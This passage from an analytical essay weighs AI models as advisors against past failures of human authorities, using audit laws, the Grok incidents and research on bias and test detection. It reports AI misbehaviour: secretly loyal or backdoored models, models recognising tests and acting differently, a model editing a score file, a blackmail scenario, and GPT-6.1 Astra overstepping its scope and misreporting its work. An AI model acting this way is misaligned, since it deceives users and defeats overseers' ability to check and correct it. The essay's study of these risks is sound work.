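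The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the stronger of the two. It applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must have an independent audit every year. The company hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish the auditor's report, with secrets removed, within 30 days of receiving it.

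The ban on payment by results prevents the most blatant kind of bribe, but the rating agencies' trouble came mostly from wanting to win the next deal. An auditor in Illinois still gets paid for a harsh report, but the company can hire someone else the following year. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need these audits, so an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its business.

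Publication gives the auditors some protection that the raters didn't have. The published report must describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor examined and any conflicts of interest, so a careless audit is easier to recognise. The state could go further and assign auditors itself, or make companies keep the same auditor for several years.

California's law regulates AI auditors rather than AI companies. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state from 2029 and must refuse work where a financial or business interest would probably impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the official summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit.

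AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to have an audit, but it prepares for other laws that might, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Until such laws take effect, a company that wants an audit will normally choose and pay the auditor. An earlier draft exempted the audit fee from its ban on financial interests, so the drafters evidently expected the audited company to pay. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets rules for the outside organisations that check whether AI systems comply with state law. An analyst told MLex (2026) that more audit requirements were likely to follow.

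Companies also have some influence over these laws. New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its AI law after months of negotiation and heavy lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The industry also fought the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition.

Even an independent audit in Illinois would reveal little about the quality of AI advice, because it checks how a company manages the risk of catastrophes. A catastrophe is a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company could pass even if its chatbot recommended sponsors' products or flattered millions of people.

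### What happened with Grok

An owner can influence advice more directly than a customer can. Most chatbots work from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. The company writes these instructions and can change the answers for everyone by adding a single sentence.

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on X, the social network he also controls. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for adding them without approval, and the company removed them.

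On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone, whom it didn't name, had altered the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change. xAI promised to review changes more strictly, have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock and publish its system prompts.

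A second kind of incident came in July with a new model, Grok 4. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's displayed searches showed that it looked on X for what Musk had written on the subject before answering. Other users got similar results. The published system prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what xAI or Musk might have said. The company then added an instruction to the system prompt not to rely on the beliefs of xAI or Musk.

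The May incident came from an instruction that a person wrote, which anyone reading the prompt would have seen. The deference in July came from training, and apparently nobody had asked for it. Publishing the prompt is a good remedy for the first problem but not for the second, which users discovered only because they could watch the model search for Musk's opinions. If the model had absorbed those opinions in training, it would not have needed to look them up.

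Exposure worked within hours or days in all these cases. Competition is harder to judge, because a user who distrusts Grok can easily switch to another chatbot, but people who share Musk's opinions may like Grok better for agreeing with him.

### The argument about hidden loyalties

All of these faults were obvious enough for ordinary users to find. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered a much more careful owner in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They discuss future systems more capable than those of 2025, and they don't claim that any company has done what they describe.

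Davidson and his co-authors observe that nobody can seize power alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems took over much of that work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors worry more about secret loyalties than about AI systems that openly obey one person, which would also be dangerous but which other people could see and object to. A secretly loyal model would behave normally in tests and everyday use while serving one person's interests when it matters. A small group with privileged access to a company's training process might be able to instil such a loyalty, and it could spread if the company used that model to help build the next one.

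An advisor of this kind would be hard to catch. It could answer nearly every question honestly and bias its advice only on the few decisions that mattered to whoever controlled it. Its overall accuracy would stay high, and no user would see enough cases to notice a pattern.

Experiments support parts of the argument. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that found it had access to the model's internal workings and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model.

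In both experiments, researchers deliberately gave the models something to hide. The results show that a company could give a model a simple hidden aim, and that outsiders who can only ask the model questions may miss it. A hidden loyalty to a person is harder to build, because the model would have to recognise which of thousands of different decisions affected that person. The people building it would also have to keep it from colleagues who inspect the training data. How hard this would be depends on the company's internal controls, which outsiders mostly can't see.

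The usual counter-pressures do little here. Users can't expose a problem they don't notice, a rival's model helps only if people have a reason to doubt the first one, and a published specification shows only what the company says it intended. The audit experiment suggests that inspectors with full access to the model and its training data would be a better safeguard. Illinois entitles its auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, but only to judge whether a company complies with the law.

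### Rules on what models may answer

Governments can also put pressure on AI advice openly. China and the United States both have rules about the political content of AI answers, but the Chinese rules cover every AI service offered to the public in the country, while the American rules cover only AI that the federal government buys.

| | China's Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | US Executive Order 14319, July 2025 |
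|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| What they must do | Uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the country's image | Supply models that are truthful and ideologically neutral |
| How officials check | Security assessments and registration | Contract terms and documents from the seller |
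| What happens to offenders | Warnings, suspension of the service or prosecution | Loss of the contract, and the cost of removing the model |

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets numerical requirements for applying the rules. A company must keep a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. The second list prevents a company from avoiding risk by having its model refuse every political question, so the model has to give acceptable answers to some of them.

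In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse when the questions were in English, so censored Chinese training text is probably not the whole explanation.

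Users can tell that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but not when it gives a slanted answer. Slant is also harder to measure than refusal, because someone has to decide what the right answer is. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as American models did. The Center belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants American models to win, so someone else should check its choice of questions. The direction of the result fits what Pan and Xu found.

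The American order doesn't restrict what a company offers to the public. It also lets a model give a partisan answer when the user asks for one, and lets sellers show compliance by disclosing documents such as their system prompts. But its title is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and the only ideology it singles out is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". A company that wants federal contracts has reason to work out which answers officials would call biased, much as American intelligence analysts knew in 2002 which conclusions would be welcome. The company may also not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so the order could change the answers everyone gets. Researchers could check for this by asking American models from before and after July 2025 the same political questions, though companies might have changed their models for other reasons too.

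People outside China are well protected from the Chinese rules. They can use other models, and they can alter some of the Chinese ones because DeepSeek and several of its competitors publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. DeepSeek's own app still gave the original answers.

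People inside China have much less protection. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, the government blocks many foreign websites, and all domestic companies have to follow the same rules. A Chinese user can compare several competing chatbots and find that they agree about the events of 1989, or all decline to discuss them, because of those rules rather than the evidence. Agreement among Soviet biologists after 1948 was equally weak evidence, but a Soviet student could see from the newspapers that the Party had chosen a side.

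## Where AI advisors differ from human authorities

Bias is easier to measure in an AI advisor than in any of the five historical authorities. An AI model can answer a thousand versions of a question in an afternoon, and if each version starts a new chat with no memory, no answer affects the next. Nobody could have tested the CIA this way in 2002, by asking it to judge the same aluminium tubes a thousand times and changing only the name of the country buying them. But AI models may also go wrong in ways those authorities couldn't, so the precedents overstate some dangers of AI advice and understate others.

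### One question, many times

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that models don't disclose. In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years, and only the company's name varies. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes them, than when it was another company. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

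A model could reasonably take that question to be about the named company's prospects. So Betley and colleagues also showed models a sceptical tweet that tagged one AI company, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with language models. The tag should have made no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

In a third test, the user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that a high answer would send money to a good cause and a low one to a bad cause, or the reverse. An unbiased model would give the answer that helped the good cause half the time. GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so about 90% of the time.

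These tests can't rank the companies, because Betley and colleagues developed most of them on Claude models, and a model may look unbiased only because it has no preference between the outcomes. Models' biases towards their own makers were small, and newer models were generally less biased than older ones.

A single answer can't reveal this kind of bias, so a researcher needs many. Suppose a chatbot normally recommends a product in 50% of its answers, but in 55% when the manufacturer is an advertiser. A researcher would need about 1,560 answers to each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Griffin and Tang couldn't ask the rating analysts to judge the same CDO again for a different bank. The precedents are too pessimistic about detecting bias, because an outsider with a modest budget can now run an experiment that wasn't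 possible in the older cases.

### When a model recognises the test

Test questions become less reliable once researchers publish them with the answers, because the text can end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then repeat an answer they couldn't have worked out. Spiro had to check his forecasting results for this problem. Changing a detail in each question helps, because a memorised answer may no longer fit.

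Models can also often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's users write.

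These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. The evidence is mixed on whether models look for signs of a test without being asked and behave differently when they find them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but internal patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, though switching off part of a network may disturb it in other ways. In the giraffe test, Betley and colleagues found that telling models they were in an evaluation reduced their bias on average.

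By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. Both results can be true, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguish internally between test prompts and real ones.

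How often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor guide to how often it notices. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may just mention them less. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic conceding that Claude Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

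Repeated testing still works, though less well, when a model can recognise some of the tests. Suppose the chatbot that favours advertisers recognises 80% of tests and answers those without bias. The measured difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1, so the researcher needs about 39,000 answers to each version instead of 1,560, which is still feasible. A human institution nearly always knows when it is being inspected, so even a model that recognises most tests is easier to test undetected than the Post Office was.

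### Reading a model's reasoning and internal states

The commission that investigated the Iraq Estimate had to ask analysts what they had been thinking two years earlier, and the analysts were not under oath. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the company that runs them can read that reasoning at the time.

The written reasoning can mislead, though. In one version of the giraffe test, an estimate above 40 million would have sent money to the bad cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then gave 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest best estimate. A Qwen model from Alibaba wrote openly that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause.

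In another test, Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT-5.5's choices correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it had stated in separate chats. When it had a clock whose digits it could have used to randomize, it often decided what the digits would mean only after reading them, and the correlation was still 0.53. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to detect their own bias, or that training may have penalized them for admitting it.

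AI models' reasoning may not be getting easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its newest released model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

A second approach is to look inside the model. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Anthropic's researchers developed a method, the Jacobian lens, for translating those numbers into words. For each layer they measured how a small change in its numbers, h, alters the numbers in the last layer, h_final, at the same point in the text and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

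J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to write, now or later, even if it never does.

For example, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" scored highly partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern helped produce the answer.

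Anthropic has used the method to look for dishonesty, and Curveball's interrogators had no comparable tool. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. While the model wrote the false figures, the method gave the word "manipulation" a high score. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even when the request was ordinary and the output looked unremarkable.

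According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the method is approximate and incomplete, finds mainly concepts that fit a single word or piece of a word, and produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The patterns it finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model can recall simple facts without them.

Inspecting a model is also better suited to finding concealment than error. A model that has learned something false, as the credit raters had about house prices, isn't concealing anything. Inspection could therefore help a good deal against capture and secret aims, but little against honest error.

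Only people with access to a model's internal numbers can use the method. Anthropic has published code that works on models with public weights, but outsiders can't apply it to ChatGPT or Claude without the companies' help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that models' ability to recognise tests increasingly affects evaluations done from outside. The precedents are too pessimistic for investigators with full access, but everyone else is closer to the position of the postmasters, who could see Horizon's totals but not Fujitsu's records.

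### One update for every user

Lysenko's followers went on teaching his biology after he lost power, but a company that runs its own AI model can replace it for every user within days, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering.

Horizon shows that this isn't enough. It was also central software that one company could repair quickly, but that did little for postmasters while the Post Office denied that it needed repair. Repairing the software also didn't return anyone's money or overturn a conviction. Similarly, correcting a chatbot does nothing for someone who has already acted on its old advice, unless the company checks its records and warns them.

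An update to an AI advisor can spread a fault as quickly as a fix. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asks one health question a week, and an update makes one answer in 10,000 dangerously wrong. In the first week, 120,000 people would get a dangerous answer. If OpenAI gave the update to 1% of users first, the number would be 1,200, and the other 99% would serve as a comparison group. Medicine usually has such groups without planning them, because doctors adopt new treatments at different times. With an AI advisor, someone has to create them deliberately and measure the right thing. OpenAI did test its GPT-4o update on a small group, but those users liked being flattered, so their approval didn't reveal the problem.

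Updates also make earlier test results out of date, since a bias that researchers measured in March may have disappeared or grown by June. Models with public weights are an exception, because anyone can keep an old copy. The copy keeps its faults, but it gives researchers a fixed version to study.

A willing owner can thus correct an AI advisor faster than the five cases suggest, but people will have less time to notice a new fault before it reaches everyone.

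### Dissent on request

An AI model has no career to protect. Fear of losing one kept some human experts silent, which did great harm in the Soviet Union and some harm elsewhere. Joseph Rapoport lost his Party membership for defending genetics in 1948, and two American analysts had to leave their centre after they pressed it to correct its Iraq assessments. An AI model will also argue against its own answer whenever a user asks.

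Dissent is easy to get from an AI model, but it is a weaker warning than dissent from an informed critic. A critic's objection is useful partly because informed critics object more often when an authority is wrong. A model will write a case against almost any answer, right or wrong, so merely receiving one shouldn't change a user's mind. Only the arguments in it should, and the user has to be able to judge them.

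A model's arguments for the other side come from the same training data as its original answer. If the data lack an important fact, the model will probably leave it out of both. Asking for the other side is still worthwhile when the model has the relevant facts but didn't mention them, as can easily happen after a leading question.

A human dissenter can also outlast the authority. Soviet geneticists who lost their posts still knew genetics, and they could teach it again after 1964. When a company retrains a model, the old answers survive only if somebody saved them or kept a copy of the weights. Applied to AI advisors, the precedents overstate the problem of fear of speaking up, but they may also overstate the chance that someone with a different view will still be there when people are ready to listen.

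### Aims that nobody chose

The historical sources were mistaken, bought or coerced. Investigators could look for whoever had bought or coerced a source by asking who benefited from its judgements and tracing payments or appointments. An AI advisor might instead act on aims that emerged in training without anyone choosing them, in which case there would be no customer or patron to find.

Claude's bias towards Anthropic could be a mild example. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company tries to train into the model, states that Claude should not privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users. Betley and colleagues therefore think the bias is probably unintended. They suggest that Claude may have picked it up from other passages in the constitution about Anthropic's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success. They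 don't claim that Claude pursues this preference in other settings. They also looked for signs that current models deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities because of such values, and found none.

A more prominent case is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the model's release, which had been planned for October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued without asking permission, or relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

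The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI still has to investigate what made the new version worse.

None of this shows that GPT-6.1 Astra had aims of its own. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may overstep its instructions to do so, but its aim is still the one its developers gave it. The inaccurate reports matter more for advice, because a user who can't see the work has to rely on the report. But training that rewards apparent success could produce inaccurate reports too.

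The public evidence is also limited. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but nobody has named the evaluations. Without knowing the tests and the failure rates, outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. OpenAI says a different model bypassed its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, so that incident isn't evidence about Astra.

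The decision also does not show that the models OpenAI has released are free of the same fault. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests of GPT-6 Astra by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests in simulation, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation may have influenced some of its behaviour.

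The decision compares well with one precedent. OpenAI acted on bad test results before release, whereas S&P held back its revised CDO model for more than a year.

An experiment could help to show whether a model that overstates its success has a bad habit or an aim. If it does so only because training rewarded finished tasks, it should overstate its success equally often whatever the consequences. If it is trying to avoid replacement, it should do so more often when an honest report would lead to a new model taking over. Until researchers have results from such experiments on many models, nobody can say how common unchosen aims are. None of the five cases involved an unchosen aim, so they can't help to answer that question, and they understate this risk.

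### One advisor for every subject

Each historical authority covered a single subject, which left people in other fields free to object. The physicists who signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko had learned nothing from him, and their institutes later gave geneticists somewhere to work. If physicists, biologists and government officials all consult the same AI advisor, they are less likely to correct one another.

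Trust can also carry over from one subject to another. Qian Xuesen's success with rockets led people to take his opinion about births more seriously. Similarly, someone who finds a chatbot reliable about recipes may trust it about drug doses.

Because AI advisors cover many subjects, researchers can detect a general habit such as flattery on questions with known answers, without waiting for the outcome of harder ones. Good performance on questions with known answers is weaker evidence that a model will do well on others. Companies can train models on questions they can score, so a model may do very well on those and much worse on the rest.

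*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) imagines a future in which rival AI advisors come to agree on precise facts about the near future, because users lose bets when their advisor is wrong. Some of the losing advisors then develop worldviews that are extremely hard to test, and people stay loyal to the advisor they started with. Gooen labels the piece speculative fiction, so it is not evidence, but it fits the contrast between weather forecasts, which anyone can check the next day, and population policy, which is much harder to check.

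This difference makes the precedents too optimistic, because the help that geneticists got from physicists may not be available next time.

### When nobody can judge the advisor

All five failures were discovered because someone outside the source could check its claims. An AI advisor that outperformed everyone able to judge it would remove that protection.

Critics see early signs of this in Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* points out that some of the formal tests had become too easy for the model, which achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task with a threshold of 100. Anthropic then judged how autonomously the model could work mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff and qualitative impressions. Apollo Research couldn't produce meaningful results because the model recognised its tests too often. *Claude Opus 4.6 System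 Card Part 1* adds that most of the report consisted of Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision.

Betley and colleagues found that an AI judge can favour answers labelled as coming from a particular model, which is a reason to be careful with that arrangement. They asked Anthropic's coding agent to pick the best of four answers to questions about mathematical proofs. The same model had written all four, but the researchers had labelled them at random with the names of different models. The agent picked the answer labelled as Claude's largest model 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. An unbiased judge would have picked each 25% of the time. On another set of questions, telling the agent to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. Hiding the labels is easy, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judge shares with the model it is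 judging.

The usual reply is that many results are easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. People who can't follow a weather model's equations can still check its forecasts against the weather. Among the precedents, the nuclear inspectors needed only a calendar to see that 7 July 2000 was not a Wednesday, and Petr Konstantinov didn't have to settle how heredity works to show that vernalisation barely raised yields.

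This works well when an answer comes with its own proof, or when the outcome arrives soon. It works less well when the advice depends on what the advisor chose to mention. In another of their tests, Betley and colleagues had a user ask for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a 2001 paper on how employees can reshape their work. It did so in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A user could look up every paper on the list, find each summary accurate, and still get slanted advice.

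Repeated testing can catch that kind of slant without an expert judge. A tester can see that the research on interesting work shouldn't depend on who is hiring, even without knowing how much an interesting job matters. But repeated testing will miss a mistake that stays the same in every version of a question. Song Jian's projections would have come out the same whoever had asked for them. If an AI advisor misjudged how families respond to a limit on births, it could give the same wrong answer thousands of times, and a country that followed its advice might not discover the mistake for 15 years or more.
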